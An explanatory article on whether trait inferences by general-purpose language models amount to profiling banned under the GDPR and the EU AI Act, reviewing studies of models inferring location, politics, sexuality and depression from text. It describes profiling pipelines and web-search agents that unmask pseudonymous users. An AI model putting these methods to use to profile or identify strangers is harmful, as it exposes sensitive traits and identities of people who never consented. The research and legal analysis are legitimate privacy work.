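# When inferences by general-purpose language models amount to prohibited profiling

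## What an incidental inference is and which rules might forbid it

An incidental inference is a conclusion about a person's traits drawn by an AI model that was not built or offered for that purpose. The term applies mainly to general-purpose language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these models to write, translate, program and look things up, but the models can also estimate a stranger's age, home town, politics, sexual orientation or health from forum posts. In the European Union, two laws bear on such inferences. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the handling of personal data since 2018. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI systems and bans a short list of practices outright. Neither has a rule written specifically for incidental inferences, so whether they are forbidden depends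 on the laws' general definitions.

### How a model that continues text comes to guess at traits

A language model is first trained to assign a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Developers run it on a large body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually followed more probable. Nobody needs to label the texts with their authors' religion or income, but who wrote a text affects which words come next. A post that opens with a complaint about a third night shift on the ward is more likely to mention patients than clients, and a writer who uses "wee" and "outwith" is more likely to name Dundee than Denver.

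The point has a simple mathematical form. Let *x* be the text so far, *w* the next word and *z* some trait of the writer, such as region or occupation. Probability theory then gives

P(w | x) = Σ_z P(w | x, z) · P(z | x)

The model has to get the left side right. The last factor, P(z | x), is the probability that the writer has trait *z* given what he or she has written, which is the number a profiler would want. The formula explains why models that predict text well also tend to guess traits well, since a network whose predictions took no account of the writer would do worse at its task. It does not show that a trained network computes this sum or stores the trait as a separate quantity. After this training on prediction, developers train the model further to follow instructions, and a user can then ask for the estimate in plain words.

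How strongly a single clue suggests a trait also depends on how common the trait is. Suppose 5% of a population has some trait (its base rate) and a certain phrase is four times as common among those people as among everyone else. The odds that a random writer has the trait are 5 to 95. If the writer uses the phrase, the odds rise to 20 to 95, or a probability of about 17%, so a model that named the trait on this evidence would be wrong about five times in six. Three independent clues of the same strength would raise the probability to about 77%. Clues in real writing are seldom independent, so their combined strength has to be measured by experiment.

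An inference of this kind differs from the recall of training data, which was the main concern of earlier privacy research on language models. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) examines what models can infer about people from text supplied at the time of use. The person need not appear in the training data, so deleting their records from it would not prevent the inference. The paper also explores chatbots that try to draw out personal details through seemingly harmless questions. Those fall outside the definition of an incidental inference because someone has set the chatbot up to collect the details.

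The word "inference" has two other uses. Engineers use it for any running of a trained model. The AI Act's definition of an AI system also relies on the verb "infers", which there refers to how a system derives outputs from its input, whatever the outputs are about. A chatbot that translates a recipe performs inference in both senses but may conclude nothing about anyone.

### Requested and unrequested inferences

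A requested inference is one that a user asks for, with a question such as "is the author of this text gay?" The model can decline to answer, and if it does answer, somebody can check the answer or complain about it. An unrequested inference is one that the model draws without being asked. The model may mention it, or it may show up only as a change of tone, a recommendation or a stored note, or not at all. Instructing a model to refuse certain questions will not prevent such inferences, because nobody asked for them.

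Four cases mark out the ground.

- Case A: A user pastes a friend's messages into a chatbot and asks whether the friend is gay. The user is acting privately and has no professional reason to ask.
- Case B: A recruiter pastes an applicant's social media posts and asks what they suggest about the applicant's politics and health. The posts name no party and no diagnosis.
- Case C: A manager pastes the typed messages from a team's work chat and asks who is unhappy.
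- Case D: A person asks an assistant for help with an essay. From the drafts the assistant concludes that the person is depressed, and it writes this into its memory, a store of notes that it can draw on in later conversations. Nobody asked about the person's health.

In case D the user is the person assessed, but in cases A, B and C it is someone else, who may never learn that the question came up. The recruiter and the manager also ask on behalf of an organisation that can act on the answer by rejecting an applicant or moving someone off a team.

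### Whose data, which data and who is responsible

The GDPR's *CHAPTER I*, hosted by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person can be identified indirectly, through an online identifier or a combination of social and economic details, so a set of messages may still be personal data after the name is removed. The definition doesn't require the information to be true or to come from the person it concerns.

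Article 9(1), in the CNPD's *CHAPTER II*, prohibits processing special category data. These include genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, and data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. They also include any personal data "revealing" someone's race or ethnic origin, politics, religion, philosophical convictions or membership of a trade union. Ten exceptions follow, including explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public. Much of the case law concerns when neutral-looking data reveal such information.

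Depression falls under health, which the GDPR defines to include mental health. Unhappiness is harder to classify. A bad mood after a reorganisation is not on the GDPR's list of special categories, but a model's report that an employee has seemed hopeless for months comes close to a statement about mental health.

Profiling, in Article 4(4), is any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. The article gives examples, including health, interests, behaviour, reliability and performance at work, but the words "in particular" leave the list open, so politics and sexuality can count too. The definition does not require a stored file, a long period of observation or a decision at the end, so a single question to a chatbot about one named person can meet it. Unrequested inferences less clearly count, because the data must be used "to evaluate" someone.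 A note in an assistant's memory looks like an evaluation. An association inside the network that never affects an output is much harder to describe that way, and the article does not settle whether it counts.

The GDPR and the AI Act define biometric data differently. Both definitions cover data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and both give facial images and fingerprints as examples. The GDPR also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, omits this condition, so its definition is wider. Typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic that software can measure. Whether the wording of a message also counts is a separate question, and how far the AI Act applies to chatbots depends largely on the answer.

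The two laws also assign responsibility differently. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever determines why and how personal data are processed, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under the AI Act, responsibility depends on a party's role in relation to the AI system. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), employees who act under a company's procedures and control are not deployers themselves, so the deployer is usually the organisation. One firm can hold several of these roles at once, but being a provider under the AI Act does not make it a controller under the GDPR.

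Under its household exemption, the GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activity. The AI Act also exempts individuals from a deployer's duties when they use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission interprets this second exemption narrowly. Freelancers, journalists and doctors at work count as professionals, and a system's provider keeps all its own duties even if every customer is a private individual.

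### Two laws side by side, and two Article 5s

The GDPR still applies to AI alongside the AI Act. Article 2(7) of the Act, in the consolidated text of July 2026 that appears in EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, provides that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, with a reservation for Articles 4a, which concerns the detection of bias, and 59. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the Act as product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights built in, and the GDPR as a law that directly enshrines fundamental rights. A company therefore has to comply with both. The European Commission gives the example of emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons, which the AI Act exempts from a ban but which remains fully subject to data protection and employment law.

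It is less clear how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together in detail. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, raises the possibility that an automated decision could satisfy an exception in the GDPR and still involve a practice that the AI Act bans. The ban seems to hold in that case, since permission under one law does not cancel a prohibition in another, but no court has had to decide the question in those terms. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, have been preparing joint guidelines. In June 2026 *A view from Brussels*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a first draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

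The GDPR may change. Legislators are negotiating a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and the member states' governments settled their position in October 2026. They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Both laws have an Article 5, and the two are easy to mix up. Article 5 of the AI Act is a list of banned practices. The original eight are:

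- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- prediction of crimes from profiling or personality traits alone
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- inference of emotions at work and in education
- biometric categorisation by traits such as race, politics or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification in public places by the police

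The sixth and seventh prohibitions come closest to covering incidental inference, though each has conditions that narrow it. A separate Omnibus on AI, already law, added two more, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* as child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes made without consent. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Neither covers guesses about traits.

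The bans apply to practices, not to the underlying technology, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. A general-purpose chatbot is therefore legal in itself, but a particular use of it may be banned. The European Commission holds in its guidelines, which are not binding, that the bans cover general-purpose systems and that "use" includes misuse, even misuse the provider could not foresee. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote in early 2026, no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5.

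Article 5 of the GDPR sets principles for all processing of personal data, whether or not the data are on the Article 9 list, but bans no particular practice. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. A controller may not use data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one, and may use no more data than the purpose requires. The data must be accurate, and the controller must take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors. It must also limit how long it keeps data in identifiable form, keep them secure, and be able to demonstrate compliance. The accuracy principle is the difficult one for inferences, because it is hard to justify storing a guess about someone that is wrong five times in six. Even a correct guess may be unfair to someone who wrote the text for a friend or colleague and had no idea that anyone would analyse it.

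Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act uses the term "prohibited profiling". The GDPR defines profiling but does not ban it as such. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data whether or not any profiling takes place, and Article 22 restricts certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling and uses it in only one of its original bans, the one on crime prediction. A third law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, bans a use of profiling by name. Its Article 26(3) forbids platforms to show people advertisements based on profiling with special category data. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), this ban applies even where the platform has a valid legal basis and an exception under the GDPR.

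A shop that estimates a customer's taste in shoes, with a proper legal basis, is profiling but breaks no ban, while an employer that records a diagnosis a worker mentioned over lunch may breach Article 9 of the GDPR without profiling anyone. When applied to a chatbot's guess, "prohibited profiling" is useful shorthand for an evaluation of a person that Article 5 of the AI Act or Article 9 of the GDPR forbids.

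## Experiments on author profiles and political leaning

Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran the first broad test of off-the-shelf language models as profilers, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Earlier programs could guess an author's sex or age, but each needed training on texts whose authors' traits the developers already knew. Staab and colleagues skipped that training and asked a general-purpose model to infer a person's traits from their comments.

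### Eight traits from Reddit comments

The comments came from Reddit, a website of topic forums called subreddits, where most people write under a pseudonym. The researchers collected 520 public profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They used only comments from 381 subreddits where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, such as forums for particular cities, professions or age groups. They looked for eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

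Reddit profiles do not list these facts, so two of the researchers established the right answers by reading the comments and recording every trait they could work out. They scored each label from 1 to 5 for their certainty and for its difficulty. At difficulty 1 the writer states the fact outright, and at difficulty 5 the reader has to combine clues and search the web. Unlike the models, the labellers could see which subreddit a comment came from. The main test used the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3. When the labellers checked each other on about a quarter of the data, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels.

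The prompt described the model as an expert investigator and the task as a guessing game. The model had to reason step by step about the content and language of the comments, then make three guesses at each trait, in order. For traits such as income and education, it chose from a fixed list. A guess at someone's age counted as correct if it was within five years of their actual age. The models refused few of these requests.

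GPT-4, the strongest of the nine models tested, put the right answer first in 85.5% of cases (top-1 accuracy) and included it among its three guesses in 95.2% (top-3 accuracy). It did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama-2 to 66% for the largest. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer is in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

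The two researchers spent a combined 112 hours or so labelling the profiles. GPT-4 labelled the same profiles in 27.5 minutes, with eight requests running at once, for about $20. At $20 an hour, the human work would have cost about $2,250, so the model was roughly 240 times as fast and cost about a hundredth as much.

The 85.5% score covers only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible labels (eight traits for each of 520 profiles), the ones where a human labeller had found an answer in the text and was reasonably certain of it. Nearly three quarters of all the labels had a difficulty of 1 or 2, which means that the writer had stated the fact or come close to it. The labels are also inferences, so a mistake that the labeller and the model share counts as a success. GPT-4 read such comments about as well as a careful person, at far lower cost, but it would surely be right less often about a Reddit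 user picked at random.

Memorised training data do not seem to explain the result. The researchers gave several models the openings of 720 comments and asked for the rest, but the models reproduced little beyond famous jokes, web addresses and similar stock text. Even after a commercial anonymisation tool had blanked out every place name it detected, GPT-4 got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

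None of the eight traits is on the GDPR's Article 9 list. Age, sex, income, education, occupation, location, relationship status and place of birth are ordinary personal data, although place of birth can hint at ethnic origin and a partner's sex can reveal sexual orientation. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about inferences of politics, health or sexuality.

### Invented people in place of real ones

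Staab and colleagues did not publish the Reddit profiles, because they contained too much about real people, so nobody else could rerun the test on the same data. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) offered a substitute called SynthPAI, made up of invented people and comments. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles covering the same eight traits, each with a writing style. Language models then played these people in 103 simulated Reddit threads, with instructions to let the profile show strongly without stating any trait outright. A human reviewed all 7,823 comments and marked what a reader could infer from them.

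With the original prompt, GPT-4 reached 76%, the best result among 18 models. Scores were about ten points lower than on the real profiles, but the drop was similar for every model, so the ranking hardly changed. The authors attribute the gap mainly to the fact that real people sometimes give their age, home town and income in a single post, which the simulated people were instructed not to do.

Using invented people reduces an experiment's validity. In a realism test, 40 participants correctly distinguished synthetic comments from real ones 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. However, they saw one comment at a time and labeled about 80% of them as human. A real person's comments over several years may differ from a simulated person's even if the difference doesn't show in any single comment.

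A bigger worry is that the clues are ones a language model associates with, say, a middle-aged nurse in Leeds, and the model being tested has probably learned much the same associations. Real nurses also write things that nobody expects of nurses. The selection of labels makes the test easier still. A human reader's conclusions matched the invented profile in 83% of cases, and the final dataset keeps only the labels that matched. It therefore leaves out people whose writing is misleading, whom a recruiter pasting in applicants' posts would regularly encounter.

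### Newer models and models that search the web

SynthPAI allows a clean comparison between generations of models. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the prompt from Staab and colleagues on it with GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also built AutoProfiler, a program that divides the work among four instances of a model. One plans, another fetches comments in batches of ten, a third extracts traits, and the last checks the growing profile for contradictions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its first column of figures comes from the original Reddit study, and the other three come from Du and colleagues' runs on SynthPAI.

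| Trait | Real profiles, GPT-4 | SynthPAI, GPT-4, same prompt | SynthPAI, GPT-5, same prompt | SynthPAI, GPT-5, AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
| Location | 86.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Age | 78.3 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
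| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Income | 62.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 raised average accuracy across the eight traits by only about two points, from 78% to 80%. Running GPT-4 inside AutoProfiler raised it by nine points, from 78% to 87%. On another dataset, AutoProfiler took only about 30 seconds and $0.59 per person. Testing a chatbot with a single question therefore probably underestimates what the same model can infer when someone puts in a little more effort.

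Du and colleagues also ran AutoProfiler on 250 active Reddit users without giving it a fixed list of traits. It returned an average of 86 details per user. More than half fell into a category the authors call sensitive, which includes health conditions and relationships. Two of the authors read a sample of 1,000 details and judged nearly all correct, but had no independent facts about the users to check them against.

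Inferred traits can also help identify a person by name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what a person had written on Hacker News, a technology forum. The summary included facts that a model had inferred, but no names, handles or links. The agent identified 226 of 338 people, or 67%, and 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers could check the names because all 338 people had linked to their LinkedIn page from their profile. They accept that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. The result still bears on the GDPR's definition of personal data, because it is difficult to call a person unidentifiable if a search costing $4 or less can find their name.

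The newest models can sometimes identify an author without the search. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who had written it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Success depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5 named under 2% of the authors it rated as completely unfamiliar.

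This experiment tested whether models could identify authors rather than infer their traits, but for prolific writers it makes inference harder to distinguish from recall. A model that recognises the writer may be able to draw on everything else that person has published, including posts about religion or politics that do not appear in the text it was given.

### Party preference from a single text

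Political opinion is on the Article 9 list. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect it in writing about other subjects. The recruiter in case B is in a similar situation. They used two groups of Americans. The first was 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who had stated that they were Republicans (1,776) or Democrats (1,735). Together, these users had written 22,265 arguments on 23 topics.

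The second group was Reddit users who had not stated a party. The researchers drew 1,000 people each from the subreddits r/Conservative and r/democrats, choosing only those whose comments there had earned more upvotes than downvotes on average. They treated the r/Conservative users as Republicans and the r/democrats users as Democrats. Then they collected up to 100 recent comments per person from other subreddits and combined each person's comments in the same subreddit into a single text. After they discarded very short and very long comments, 1,992 people remained.

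The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model that anyone can run. The prompt asked whether the writer's position was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party and allowed no other answer. It also asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

Lee and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing between two groups of equal size scores about 0.5. On single texts, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.619 and 0.534, so one text lets a model do modestly better than guessing. On single texts about non-political topics, conventional classifiers that the researchers trained on labelled examples came close to GPT-4o. The best of them scored 0.612 against GPT-4o's 0.619 on Debate.org, and 0.579 against 0.606 on Reddit. GPT-4o's main advantage on single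 texts is that it needs no labelled examples, so an employer or a neighbour can use it without training it first.

Performance varied a good deal by topic. On Debate.org, GPT-4o did almost as well with a person's arguments about religion (0.742) as with arguments about politics (0.750). It scored lower on science (0.698) and health (0.687), and lower still on sports, music, fashion and films. Both models did better on much the same topics, which tended to be those whose language resembled political debate or whose participants also discussed politics.

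GPT-4o was most confident about texts that contained words such as "abortion" and "climate", and also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Republicans and Democrats used some of the words linked to high confidence, such as "minimum wage", about equally often. The model must therefore have relied on more than how often each party uses a word, presumably on what people said about the minimum wage.

### Combining guesses about one person

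Somebody who wants to know a person's politics will usually have more than one text. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of turning many guesses into one. Suppose that the model has made five guesses about the same person:

| Text from | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking forum | Republican | 1 |
| Football forum | Republican | 1 |
| Film forum | Republican | 2 |
| Car forum | Democratic | 2 |
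| Health forum | Democratic | 4 |

A majority vote ignores the confidence ratings. Three guesses to two make the person a Republican.

In the confidence-weighted average, a Republican guess counts as 1 and a Democratic guess as 0, and each is multiplied by its confidence rating. The Republican guesses add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and all the ratings add up to 10. The average is 0.4, which rounds down to 0, so the method labels the person a Democrat.

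The maximum-confidence method takes a vote among only the guesses with the highest rating. Here that leaves only the health text, so the answer is again Democrat. This method can disagree with the weighted average. If the model had rated the cooking and football guesses at 3 each, the weighted average would be 8/14, or 0.57, which means Republican, while the maximum-confidence method would still give Democrat.

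Combining a person's texts helped most on Reddit, where each person had written in about 21 non-political subreddits. GPT-4o's score on those texts rose from 0.606 for single texts to 0.799 with the maximum-confidence method. On Debate.org, with only about five texts per person, it rose from 0.619 to 0.685. On Reddit, the method kept an average of only 2.4 texts per person, so a few revealing texts can be enough to infer someone's political leaning, even if the rest of their writing reveals little.

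The paper's most striking figure, 0.799, is also one of its least stable. Lee and colleagues obtained lower figures for the same kind of text in two further tests.

| GPT-4o on non-political Reddit text | Single text | Confidence-weighted | Maximum-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 0.606 | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| One fifth of the data at a time | 0.606 | 0.693 | 0.689 |
| After a filter for political content | 0.578 | 0.709 | 0.722 |

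The second row comes from a comparison with conventional classifiers, for which the researchers split the data into fifths. The score for single texts did not change, so the drop probably comes from having fewer guesses per person to combine.

The third row uses a stricter definition of "non-political". GPT-4o had sorted the subreddits into topics by their descriptions, and every forum outside the "Politics" category counted as general, including r/MarchAgainstNazis (under "Society") and r/climateskeptics (under "Science"). For the stricter test, the researchers trained a classifier to remove texts that read like political discussion, then tested the models on people whose writing the classifier had not seen. GPT-4o's best score was 0.722, or roughly 72 right answers in 100 for groups of equal size. A fair summary of the Reddit result is therefore a range from about 0.7 to 0.8, depending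 on how much a person has written and how strictly one defines political text.

GPT-4o's F1 score was around 0.5, no better than chance, where it rated its confidence lowest, and above 0.8 where it rated its confidence highest. On Reddit most ratings were low. Judging by those ratings, many of its guesses were nearly worthless, but it made them anyway because the prompt allowed no other answer. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern for identity. When Claude Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more, it had the right author 87% of the time, so its ratings were informative but too low to read as probabilities.

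*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, used a text whose real author did not fit the stereotype. It reports wrong guesses about the author's age and poorly calibrated confidence. Models could still guess accurately across a large sample if most people in it write more or less as their group does. Confidence would then partly measure how typical a text is, and would mislead most about people who differ from their group.

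### Partisans, two parties and older models

Lee and colleagues checked their Reddit labels. Five of them read 50 comments and guessed which of the two forums each came from. On average they were right 85% of the time, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. But the comments came from the partisan forums themselves, so the check shows only that readers can tell the forums apart, not how these users vote or what they would call themselves. People whose comments are well received in r/Conservative probably also reveal more of their politics elsewhere than the average Reddit user does, which would make the Reddit scores too high for the general public. The Debate.org labels are better because people chose their own, but they too come only from those willing to declare a party.

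Both groups include only people who support a party. A model that must answer "Republican" or "Democratic" will assign every independent to a party, and the F1 scores do not count those errors. Both groups are also split almost exactly in half, so the scores do not show the effect of a low base rate.

The European laws apply in countries with many parties, so a test that sorts Americans into two political groups is a poor guide to how well a model would place voters there. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) is slightly more relevant. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, web access and only the usernames of 1,384 people on X, formerly Twitter. These people had reported their politics in a 2018 survey, which had more participants living in the UK than in the US. The survey offered five answers,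 from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and the researchers merged the middle three into "moderate".

The models guessed political orientation less accurately than the other three traits, and o3 got it right less than half the time. GPT-4o did better but was significantly less accurate about conservatives than about liberals and moderates. If most participants were in the merged middle group, as seems likely, a program that always answered "moderate" might have scored at least as well. In a smaller test with invented accounts, the models also made guesses about accounts that X had suspended, where they could see only a name and a picture.

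Finally, the models in these political tests are old. Desai and colleagues had models judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 860 documents, and which of the two had come up with the ideas. GPT-4o got both right 27% of the time, against 91% for the best models of late 2026. This suggests that the scores from 2024 models understate how well a current model can infer political leaning, though it is hard to say by how much. GPT-5 scored only two points higher than GPT-4 on SynthPAI, and a post about a football match may contain no political signal. The largest gains may come with people whose writing a model learned in training.

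## Experiments on sexual orientation, health and emotional state

Article 9 of the GDPR covers sexual orientation and health, along with political opinion. It does not cover emotional state, although the AI Act restricts inferences about it at work and in education. Many teams have tried to detect depression in text, and several have compared the emotions readers see in a message with those its writer reports. Hardly anyone has tested whether a language model can infer a writer's sexual orientation.

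### Sexual orientation

The best-known experiment on inferring sexual orientation from online behaviour used Facebook Likes rather than text. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers, who had given an average of 170 Likes each to things such as bands, brands, films and causes. Likes are public marks of approval. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each Like, and compressed the columns into 30 numbers per person. They then fitted a formula that used those numbers to estimate the probability that a person was homosexual, and tested it on people left out of the fitting. They counted volunteers as homosexual if the "Interested in" field of their profile listed only their own sex, which was true of 4.3% of the men and 2.4% of the women.

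The paper's abstract gives the result for men as 88% of cases, but this figure is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a random person with the trait higher than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Given one gay man and one straight man picked at random, the formula would rank them correctly 88 times in 100, but this does not mean it would classify 88% of men correctly. For women, the AUC was 0.75.

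Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the formula had to rely on popular Likes such as "Britney Spears", which were each only moderately informative.

Researchers were slow to try inferring sexual orientation from writing. A 2018 systematic review, *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found 33 articles on inferring political orientation and only seven on sexual orientation. Those seven used Likes, friendship networks, profile details, location check-ins or photographs, and none used language.

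The closest thing to a direct test of a language model is *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 write-up from the research training programme MATS. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words at a time from essays that people had written for their OkCupid dating profiles in 2012, and asked whether the writer was straight, bisexual or gay. The model was right 67% of the time, while answering "straight" every time would have been right 93% of the time.

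The researchers also scored the probabilities behind the answers, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. GPT-3.5 scored 0.42, worse than the 0.29 they would have got by assigning everyone the population share of each orientation. After they adjusted the probabilities to match observed frequencies, the score improved to 0.18, so the essays probably did contain some information about orientation. The source of that information is unclear. The researchers had discarded essays with words that revealed the writer's gender, but they didn't do the same for orientation, and people on a dating site often say whom they want to meet.

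There appears to be no published measurement, even in later work, of how well a current language model infers sexual orientation from ordinary writing that doesn't mention it. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained simple classifiers on over a million Reddit comments to infer what they call sensitive attributes, but their labels cover gender, age, country and personality type, not sexual orientation. Luoto (2021), in *Sexual Dimorphism in Language, and the Gender Shift Hypothesis of Homosexuality*, counted words in published novels by heterosexual and homosexual writers, but average differences between groups of novelists don't tell a reader much about one person's messages. The user in case A, who pastes in a friend's messages, would therefore get an answer of unknown reliability.

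### What the base rate does to a guess

Suppose a classifier did exist that was right for 80% of people with a trait and for 80% of people without it. Its "yes" is then four times as common among people with the trait as among everyone else. At a base rate of 5%, a clue of that strength raises the probability only to about 17%:

P(trait | "yes") = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

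The same classifier does far better where the trait is common.

| Base rate | "Yes" answers that are correct | "No" answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 17% | 98.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |

Many experiments use groups of equal size, as Lee and colleagues did with Republicans and Democrats, so the last row applies to their scores. When a user asks about a stranger, the case is usually much closer to the top row.

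A "yes" about a single named person has only a 17% chance of being correct, even though the classifier is right about 80% of the time. The answer is still some evidence, since the probability was 5% beforehand, but the person most probably does not have the trait. A "no" adds almost nothing, because 95% of people lacked the trait to begin with. A chatbot that answered "yes, and I am right about 80% of the time" would badly mislead its user about the odds, even if both halves of the sentence were accurate.

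The right base rate for a particular friend is also hard to know, because people probably ask more often about friends they already have some reason to wonder about. If 20% of such friends are gay, a "yes" is right half the time, but nobody seems to have measured the actual share. The user may also count the same clue twice, once as the reason for asking and again when the model cites it.

The imaginary classifier is about as good as the one built from Facebook Likes. If the scores of gay and straight men form two bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 0.88 can classify about 80% of each group correctly. With 4.3% of men labelled gay, roughly 15% of the men it picked out would be gay. For women, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to about 68% of each group, and with a base rate of 2.4%, about 5% of the women it picked out would be correctly identified.

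None of this applies when the text reveals the writer's sexual orientation. For example, mentioning a husband is hundreds of times as common among gay and bisexual men as among straight men, which is enough to outweigh a low base rate.

### Depression and suicide risk

Studies of depression often have the opposite problem, because their participants are patients or people looking for help, most of whom are depressed. Lho, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, used records of 1,064 psychiatric patients aged 18 to 39 at a hospital in Seoul. Each had finished up to 50 incomplete sentences about themselves, their family, men and women, and other people. The depression labels came from a questionnaire in which patients rated their own symptoms, and 810 scored as clinically depressed.

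Without any worked examples, GPT-4o correctly classified 81% of the patients as depressed or not from their sentences about themselves, with an AUC of 0.72. Labelling every patient depressed would have been correct for 76%. Suicide risk was a fairer test because nearly half the patients (412 of 882) had scored as high risk, and GPT-4o classified 73% of patients correctly on that measure. A conventional classifier trained on numerical representations of the sentences did better on depression, with an AUC of 0.84. Psychologists designed the sentence test to draw out how people see themselves, so it should be more revealing than an ordinary email.

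*DepressLLM* (2025) reports a similar figure for personal narratives. GPT-4.5, with no extra training, reached an AUC of 0.749 at identifying people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored out of 27. Doctors commonly treat 10 as the clinical threshold.

A much larger study comes from the company that sells Ash, a therapy chatbot. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) used 3,953 people who had filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation with Ash. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, to estimate a user's score from their first week of messages. On 422 people the model had not seen, the AUC was 0.88 and the typical error was about 4 points. Because the model was trained specifically for this task, its estimates are not incidental inferences.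 The study does show how much a week of talking about one's problems can reveal, which matters for case D, where an assistant concludes that its user is depressed.

About 80% of the people in this test scored above the clinical threshold. When the model estimated that someone was above it, it was right 91% of the time, but calling everybody depressed would have been right 80% of the time. More importantly, it correctly identified only 64% of the people below the threshold. If it kept the same error rates in a population where 5% are depressed, about 12% of its positive results would be right (0.046 / (0.046 + 0.342)). Its estimates also tended towards the middle of the scale. Of the 29 people with minimal symptoms, it put one in the right band and ten at or above the clinical threshold, and of the 127 people with severe symptoms, it put 76 in a lower band. All the researchers work for the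 company, Slingshot AI, and hold shares in it.

The questionnaires are imperfect too. Tieleman and colleagues had another model search 750 transcripts for statements that contradicted the user's answers. It found such statements in 10% of the transcripts, and in a third of those from users who had reported minimal symptoms. Some apparent mistakes by the model being tested may therefore be mistakes in the questionnaire answers.

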